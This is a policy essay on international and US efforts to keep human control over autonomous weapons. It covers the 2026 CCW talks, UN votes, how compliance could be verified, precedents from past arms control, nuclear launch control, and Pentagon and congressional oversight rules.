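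Engineers could build some of Petrov's caution into a machine, for example by requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack before the system passes on an alarm. This rule would work no matter who was on duty. But it would cover only the errors its designers had foreseen, and they might not have considered that an enemy would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

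## Can states bind one another to human control?

A government willing to keep people in control of its weapons if its rivals do the same needs a promise from those rivals and a way to check it. States have discussed such a promise for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The treaty's protocols restrict weapons including landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and members could add a protocol on autonomous weapons. But they decide by consensus, so a single government can block it.

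### The Geneva conference

The members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, which draws on Reuters. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts can also recommend whether it should be binding, A News reported.

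The result falls between what the two sides wanted. In early October Washington had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted the work finished in one year, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that it pushed the can "down the road for two more years", in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

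The new mandate is stronger than the one from the previous review conference, in December 2021. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021) describes how that conference also failed to agree on treaty negotiations and let the experts continue without a concrete goal. This time the experts have a task, a deadline and a text to start from. But they too must work by consensus, so the governments that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can do the same to a binding text in 2028.

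The experts had adopted their starting text on 4 September, after three years of work. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On a natural reading, this definition covers a missile launcher together with the software that directs it from a distant server. The Pentagon's directive leaves that case unclear.

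States agreed on the words but not on what they require. In a transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" and created no new legal standards. He also rejected the text as the basis for a binding instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate such an instrument from the text, up from 42 a year earlier.

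Opponents of a treaty differ in how openly they explain their opposition. Turkey holds that existing humanitarian law is enough. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat as saying in 2023 that many delegations' priority was human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which leaves China to decide when that is. Any of them could also object on practical grounds that a state that obeys the rules loses some freedom of action at once but may never be able to prove that a rival is breaking them.

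Ukraine has more reason than most states to fear such a loss, yet it was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that a country fighting an unrestrained enemy must oppose all limits. The evidence is modest, because many possible treaties would let Ukraine keep the drones it uses most, whose pilots choose the target before the software takes over.

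The ICRC's proposal (ICRC, 2026) shows how a treaty could ban some autonomous weapons and allow others. It would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and those that target people directly. It would limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature". A tank or a warship is military by nature, while a house becomes a lawful target only if, for example, an enemy fires from it. Under this rule, Russia could not have sent drones to find their own target at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if its army had evidence that military trucks refuelled there. A ship could still fire automatically at incoming missiles.

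### Votes and declarations

Supporters of a treaty have a large majority at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China and Iran were among those that abstained.

The size of the majority has hardly changed in three years. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records 164 votes in favour in 2023. The full Assembly gave similar resolutions 166 votes in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and 164 in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

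The more important change is that by 2026 the United States was voting against, alongside Russia. In 2023 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, and the opponents were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. The wording may explain some of the change, since the 2023 resolution mainly asked for a report on countries' views, while the 2026 one called for negotiations. In any case, the number of votes overstates what a treaty would achieve. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if it bound only dozens of countries that make no such weapons.

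Governments have also tried voluntary declarations, which need no consensus. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Their commitments include training operators and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They don't commit to keeping a human in the loop, and nobody checks whether they comply.

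A series of international summits on military AI shows how quickly such support can fade. China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the one from the second, in Seoul in 2024, which the United States and more than 60 other countries signed. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused. The United States changed its position after a change of president, and it did not have to withdraw from anything or give notice.

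Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises these texts for their abstract language about responsibility, which can obscure states' existing duties under international law. Such language also makes a breach hard to prove.

### Why human control is hard to check

A satellite can photograph a drone launcher but can't show whether an officer has to approve the targets. That requirement may be a single setting, which an engineer could change overnight on every drone the network reaches. A missile silo, by contrast, takes months to build, and the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos by satellite without permission.

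An agreement on human control also has to hold during a war, when inspectors have probably left. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often fail to reach arms control agreements because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose military weaknesses. For example, an inspector who learns how a drone recognises tanks also learns how to build a decoy that fools it.

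Strike logs would provide the most direct evidence of who approved an attack. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each weapon system would record what the operator saw and did, and the state that owns it would give an international body a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the record. The hash doesn't disclose the record's contents, but a record edited later would no longer match it. If investigators asked about a particular strike, the state could open that record without revealing the rest.

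Logs could even expose rushed approvals by showing how long an officer looked at each target. Suppose an army made 1,000 strikes, 5% of them without human approval. An inspector who checked 60 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved strike. If only 1% had no approval, the chance would fall to about 45%.

These odds assume that the log is complete and accurate, but a state could leave the recorder off some of its weapons, or have software press the approval button in an officer's name. The country under attack could catch some omissions by asking for the records of strikes it had suffered. It could not easily catch a false approval, since the hash proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards. States would also have nothing to check in peacetime, when they most need to know whether a rival is preparing to cheat.

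Inspectors could learn more before a war by observing a weapon's tests. They could see whether it waits for approval, and record a hash of the approved software so that they could recognise a different version later. But they would have to examine the deployed weapons to find out whether the software had been updated.

A better target for inspection would be a separate lock that keeps the warhead disarmed until it receives an officer's code, because inspectors can examine a simple circuit without seeing the recognition software. A state could still remove the locks. If each took ten minutes, 100 technicians could convert 10,000 drones in about 17 hours. That is slower and easier to notice than a software update, but it would still give other states very little warning.

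Observers at an exercise could watch officers approve targets and ask the host to cut the radio link without telling the crew. If the drone carried on and chose a new target, the observers would know it can attack without supervision, but if it turned back, they would learn only how it was set up that day. Regular visits might still be useful, since officers who train with human approval every year will probably find it harder to fight without it, but a host could train other units in private.

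Limits on hardware are the easiest to check, but they have the least to do with who makes the decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a CNAS study of past arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest restricting the physical characteristics of AI-enabled weapons that outsiders can see. States might cap the number of large uncrewed warships, for example, or the range and payload of uncrewed aircraft. Such caps would limit the damage if a government removed human control. They wouldn't work for small drones. Ukraine built nearly two million in 2024, so inspectors who counted 99% of them would still have missed almost 20,000.

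American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, because satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In the 1979 SALT II treaty, they agreed that if either side had tested a type of missile with multiple independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. States could likewise treat every drone of a type as autonomous once anyone had seen one select its own target. But an outside observer of a test can't tell whether the software selected the target or an operator marked it before launch. If the rule covered any drone that can strike without a link to its operator, it would also treat as autonomous the Ukrainian drones whose pilots pick the target.

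### Which weapons bans have worked?

Several earlier weapons bans had weak inspections or none. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban on all military AI is probably not feasible but that narrower limits may be. In their view, states are more willing to give up a weapon if it has little military value and seems especially horrible. A ban is more likely to hold if its terms are clear, states can check compliance and few countries need to take part.

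The ban on blinding lasers met most of these conditions. States agreed to it in 1995, when a Chinese state company was already offering such a laser for sale. The ban is a protocol to the same convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. It has no inspection system, but armies have not adopted the weapon. An army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him, so it gains little from blinding him. The ban is also narrow, because it covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves armies free to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

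The record on poison gas is more mixed. Germany had accepted an 1899 ban on projectiles that spread gas, but in 1915 it released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. Many states later joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons, though some reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States had large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not respond with gas.

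Fear of retaliation therefore seems to be much of the reason states refrained from using gas. It would be hard to make states keep human control in the same way, because soldiers can tell when they have been gassed but not whether a person or a program chose them as a target. Their side wouldn't know when to retaliate. A state might also wrongly accuse its enemy of giving up human control, and give it up in response.

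The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 strengthened the ban on gas by outlawing possession as well as use and providing for inspections. By 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the large stockpile it declared, but international investigators still found its government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Inspectors could not be sure of finding weapons that Syria hid.

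Biological weapons are the closest precedent for software, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for war. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then spent years secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

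Campaigners who have given up on consensus often point to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the convention. Some groups now want to take autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty has been weakest among states near an unrestrained rival. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Moscow.

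Even a binding treaty did not keep those states in, which supports the argument against relying on oversight. A treaty without the great powers can still limit exports and make a weapon harder to defend in public. But a government facing a large army across its border will probably give those benefits less weight.

By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has better prospects than a general ban on autonomy. Its terms are fairly clear, many people find the weapons horrible, and the weapons are less useful because current software can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. But they might still be useful on parts of a front where only soldiers remain, and it would be hard to prove that a state had broken the ban. A ban on automatic missile defence would have worse prospects, because a ship that obeyed it could be left almost defenceless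 against a large salvo.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons offer the best chance of an agreement between rivals. Only nine states have them, and each has a strong reason of its own to keep a person in charge, because a mistaken launch could lead to its own destruction. Removing that person also saves little useful time if some missiles can survive an attack. A government with submarines hidden at sea can wait for confirmation and still retaliate the next day.

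On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China accepted this narrow limit alongside its main rival two months after declining to sign the broader declaration in Seoul.

No inspection system backs the sentence, and neither country is likely to let foreigners examine its nuclear command system. This matters less than it would for drones because a state would gain so little by cheating. The main exception is a state that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this case in the 1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and a small crew in a bunker lost contact with the leadership, the crew could launch the remaining missiles. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners had considered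 a fully automatic version but decided to keep people in the system.

A larger gap is that Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could make that decision in person and still act on a false alarm from an AI warning system. The United States, Britain and France had made a wider promise in 2022, to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. An early version of the 2023 Political Declaration contained similar words, but the United States removed them from the final version.

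An attempt to extend the principle to every state has divided the nuclear powers. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, but China did not. The six votes against don't mean that those states want machines to launch their missiles, because the demand also covers networks that carry warnings and messages, and the resolution ties it to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons.

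The United States and China could define the narrower promise more precisely between themselves. Their officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to a new AI dialogue. They could use that dialogue to specify which steps a person must take before a launch, and to agree that no AI warning counts as confirmed until a separate kind of sensor supports it. They could also promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, since a leader who expects to lose contact with his forces has more reason to automate them. Neither side would have to show the other its software, but the agreement would not cover Russia or any non-nuclear weapons.

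## Which forms of oversight could survive competition?

Without an agreement it can verify, a government has to choose a form of oversight it is willing to keep whether or not its adversaries do the same. In wartime its forces will be tempted to drop whatever slows them down most or fails when the enemy jams their radios. They may also keep a safeguard in name while cutting the time, staff or information it depends on. The main proposals are human approval of every strike, human supervision with a veto, limits set in advance, a short list of decisions that only people may make, and checks away from the battle, such as testing and legal review.

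### Approving strikes or vetoing them

The argument for requiring human approval of every strike is that only people can weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give software some freedom to sort intelligence, but would require "immediate human evaluation and approval" when it designates or engages a target. They concede that this takes time but argue that the delay allows more accurate judgement. That is plausible if the reviewer has ten minutes and the original images, but a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target delays the strike without making the judgement much more accurate.

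Approval also can't keep up with a salvo of missiles or reach a drone that has lost its link. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, asked whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

A supervisor with a veto adds almost no delay unless she uses it. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the air defence of North America, told senators in 2020 that the armed forces should move from a human in the loop to a human on it. Machines could then act "at the speed of relevance", and people would keep the decisions they ought to make on ethical grounds. His argument is strongest for his own job of stopping missiles. In other operations, the supervisor has to notice a rare mistake among many correct attacks, and she loses her veto when her link to the machine fails.

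In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, recommends that the Pentagon stop talking about loops at all. DiNapoli compares the problem to adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the speed and steers is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on it if the loop means keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly beside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. If the pilot orders two of them to clear an area of enemy aircraft and they choose which ones to attack, the pilot's order could count as human approval. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would say that a person who gives only the initial order is out of the loop. A government could therefore keep its promise of a human in the loop by defining the loop more broadly. The phrase also sets no minimum for what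 the person has to know or do. DiNapoli prefers meaningful human control, which people would exercise in several ways from a weapon's development through its use.

### Limits set in advance

A commander can control a weapon by setting limits before launch on the area, the kinds of target, the duration and the number of strikes, and she answers for the result. These limits work without a radio link and do not delay the attack, though they prevent the weapon from attacking good targets outside them. Their defenders argue that live supervision is only one way to control a weapon. A gun crew cannot recall an artillery shell, but it controls the shell's effects if it knows where the shell will land and has checked who is there.

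The main objection to limits set hours earlier is that they cannot account for later changes at the scene. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, said there was an expectation that "the human at the end of the delivery chain" would make the last assessment. A drone might stay within every limit and correctly identify a howitzer, yet attack it just after buses full of evacuees have stopped beside it.

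Commanders can reduce this danger by setting the time limit according to how likely civilians are to arrive in the area. Near a town, the chance that civilians arrive beside a given target after the last check might be 2% per hour. A commander who will accept a 0.5% chance can let the drone search for 15 minutes. In a desert where the hourly chance is 0.1%, she can let it search for five hours at the same risk. The method depends on her estimate of how people move, which is least reliable when fighting makes them flee.

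A drone that searches for targets may attack a place that nobody has examined, whereas a long-range missile flies to a place that somebody has, even if the scene may change during the hour or more of flight. Limits set in advance are therefore closest to real control when the drone searches a small area for a short time and few civilians could be there, as in a stretch of open sea.

### From control to command

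*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. It proposes replacing the word with "meaningful human command", an idea based on mission command, which began in the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted. In mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the outcome she wants and the risk she will accept, and lets her subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. For example, a captain with orders to hold a bridge until dawn chooses his own positions. Under the proposal, people would direct autonomous systems in a similar way.

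Mission command relies heavily on the subordinate's judgement. If the captain finds the bridge crowded with refugees, he can see that his orders no longer fit and change his plan. His commander trusts him to do so because he is competent and they understand the problem in the same way. Software that recognises howitzers has no such understanding. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command, because it depends on the context.

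Adopting the term "command" could also lower the standard for oversight. Australian doctrine lists responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability as the elements of command. An officer could still be responsible and accountable for drones that ignored every limit she had set. Calling this arrangement "command" doesn't make it safer than relying only on limits set in advance. She would still need good evidence that the drones will do what she intends.

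### Decisions reserved to people

A government could instead name a few decisions that machines may never take, even if this puts it at a military disadvantage. Nuclear launch is the clearest case, and the Red Cross would add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A short list is easy for soldiers to understand and hard for officials to weaken gradually. The objection is that a government may abandon such a promise when it feels threatened and keeping it would weaken its defences, as several of Russia's neighbours did with the landmine treaty.

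Even the nuclear rule is not fully settled in American policy. DiNapoli cites a 2024 framework from the Biden White House that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The framework accompanied a memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The rule may have lapsed with the memorandum.

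### Checks away from the battlefield

Testing, legal review, records and incident reports don't slow a weapon down in combat. They can keep a faulty weapon out of service and help engineers find out why an attack went wrong, but they can't stop a particular wrongful strike. Annett and Giordano want every system to feed a continuous archive of what it did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators told it. A drone that explodes on its target destroys the records it carries, so it would have to transmit them first, which it can't do while its signal is jammed.

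The drawback of reviewing and testing weapons comes before the battle, because a three-month review can leave troops without a useful weapon for that long. Officials can also weaken these checks without announcing any change in policy on human control, by leaving posts empty or cutting the number of tests.

| Form of oversight | Cost in speed | With a lost link | Can outsiders check it? | Supporters include |
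|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every strike | High against a salvo, almost none for a planned strike | Fails, unless a person approved the target earlier | Partly, through logs that a state could falsify | Some American defence scholars |
| Supervision with a veto | Almost none unless the supervisor intervenes | Fails | Partly, by watching exercises | American air-defence commanders; the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine |
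| Advance limits | None during the attack, but the force loses targets outside the limits | Works | Partly: they can see a strike outside a declared area, but not the target rules in the software | The Pentagon's directive; the Red Cross, alongside its proposed bans |
| Reserved decisions | Almost none for nuclear launch, more for attacks on people | Works if the weapon cannot act without an order | Hardly at all | The United States and China on nuclear use; the Red Cross on attacks on people |
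| Testing, legal review, records and incident reports | None in battle, weeks or months beforehand | Works, though records may be lost | Legislators and auditors at home can, but rivals mostly cannot | The US Senate's armed services committee |

Advance limits and institutional checks are the forms of oversight most likely to survive competition, because a force can keep both without giving up speed or range in battle. They also depend on each other, since a time limit or target list protects people only if testers have shown that the weapon stays within it. A force can add a live veto while the communications link lasts, and human approval when there is time. The United States already relies largely on such a combination.

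### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires approval from three senior officials before most autonomous weapons enter formal development, and again before they go into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need.

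In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considers a new rule on modified weapons particularly consequential. He led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. Under the 2023 version, a weapon must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. He also concludes from the directive's limits on time and area that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams without bounds.

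The 2023 revision loosened other parts. Previously, supervised defences were exempt from senior review only if people were stationed with the weapon and could shut it down by hand. The Pentagon can now protect a crewed base with a networked weapon some distance away without that review. The exemption also now covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, and for these it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. Both changes make the supervisor more dependent on a link that an enemy can jam.

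The greatest weakness of the process is that it is only a policy. A defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The overdue revision

In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews afterwards. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the revision without publicity, so it is unclear what will change.

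The stated aim of the annual reviews is a clue to which forms of oversight could survive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command and operational authorities, which is different from ensuring human judgement over each use of force. A drone that a general has lawfully released is still within the chain of command even if it then chooses its own targets for hours with nobody watching. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published in the week of the deadline, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons themselves instead of relying on definitions.

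Annett and Giordano asked for a revision every two or three years because the technology was advancing faster than the rules. An annual review would keep the rules more current, but it would also give officials a chance to loosen them every year.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law, which would stop a defence secretary from dropping it alone. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 that the committee finished on 10 June. The committee largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but says more about what a system must do:

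- allow human operators to supervise it, and to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safes that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- operate in compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement

The rule on supervision is difficult to apply to drones that lose their link. A strict reading would rule out any drone that keeps searching for targets after losing it. A looser reading would require that operators be able to supervise the drone only while the link works. The difference matters because jamming is one of the main reasons to want autonomy.

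The committee would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses usually outnumber accidents, so recording them helps engineers find a fault before it kills somebody. The text bans the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill a week earlier.

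Most of the text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. That is modest evidence that legislators of both parties will support oversight that does not require a person to approve every shot.

It is not yet law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defence bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the two chambers have to agree on a final text. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because of disputes over total spending and military action against Iran. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating at the end of that month. It is unclear whether the sections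 on autonomy will survive. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers and could propose the same rules again.

### Pressure on testing and review

Under the Senate text, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If the number of tests fell in proportion, from 3,000 to 1,000, passing every test would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, instead of 0.1%.

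Defense Secretary Hegseth had already ordered the office's staff cut by about half in May 2025, saying a review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. He made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

Some testing could move to a new robotics command. The Senate bill would create the command and give it its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would know the weapons well, but they would work for an organisation whose purpose is to field them. In early December, support for the command in the final bill looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing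 AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Hegseth has also pushed to speed up legal and safety reviews, in a memo on counter-drone equipment signed on 28 September. Under the memo, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials are to grant interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and commanders should consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment.

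Hegseth's stated reason is the danger from drones, which he calls "the defining threat of our time". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) links the memo to a surge in unauthorised drones over American bases. In the corrected version, dated 5 November, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, and he told officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

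Delaying counter-drone equipment for a longer review is a risk. If a base without the equipment has a 2% chance each month of a damaging drone attack, three more months of review add a risk of about 6%. The longer review is worth it only if it cuts the chance of an equally damaging accident by more than six percentage points. The military services can also save time, with little loss of safety, by sharing sound test results.

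The memo makes refusing harder than approving. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and one who has not answered within 30 days can expect the requester to notify Hegseth's office. This gives a lawyer with a vague doubt a strong reason to approve the weapon.

The memo is still only mild evidence of erosion. Some of the equipment it covers, such as passive sensors, is not a weapon, and the weapons are for use against drones, not people. The Pentagon also says in its announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer), that the memo does not change the rules for using such equipment or authorise anyone to break the law. The evidence would be much stronger if the Pentagon applied the same ten-day target to drones that hunt for people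 or vehicles.

Staff shortages may do more damage than the deadlines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service. Such monitoring is how a force would discover that a weapon no longer behaves as it did in tests. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, which are not binding. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought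 it unlikely to fill the rest.

The Pentagon has tightened at least one rule. Since 8 September, it has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions in its software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In the same guidance, the Pentagon praises AI for making programmers faster. An hour's delay for review does far less harm in programming than it would in combat.
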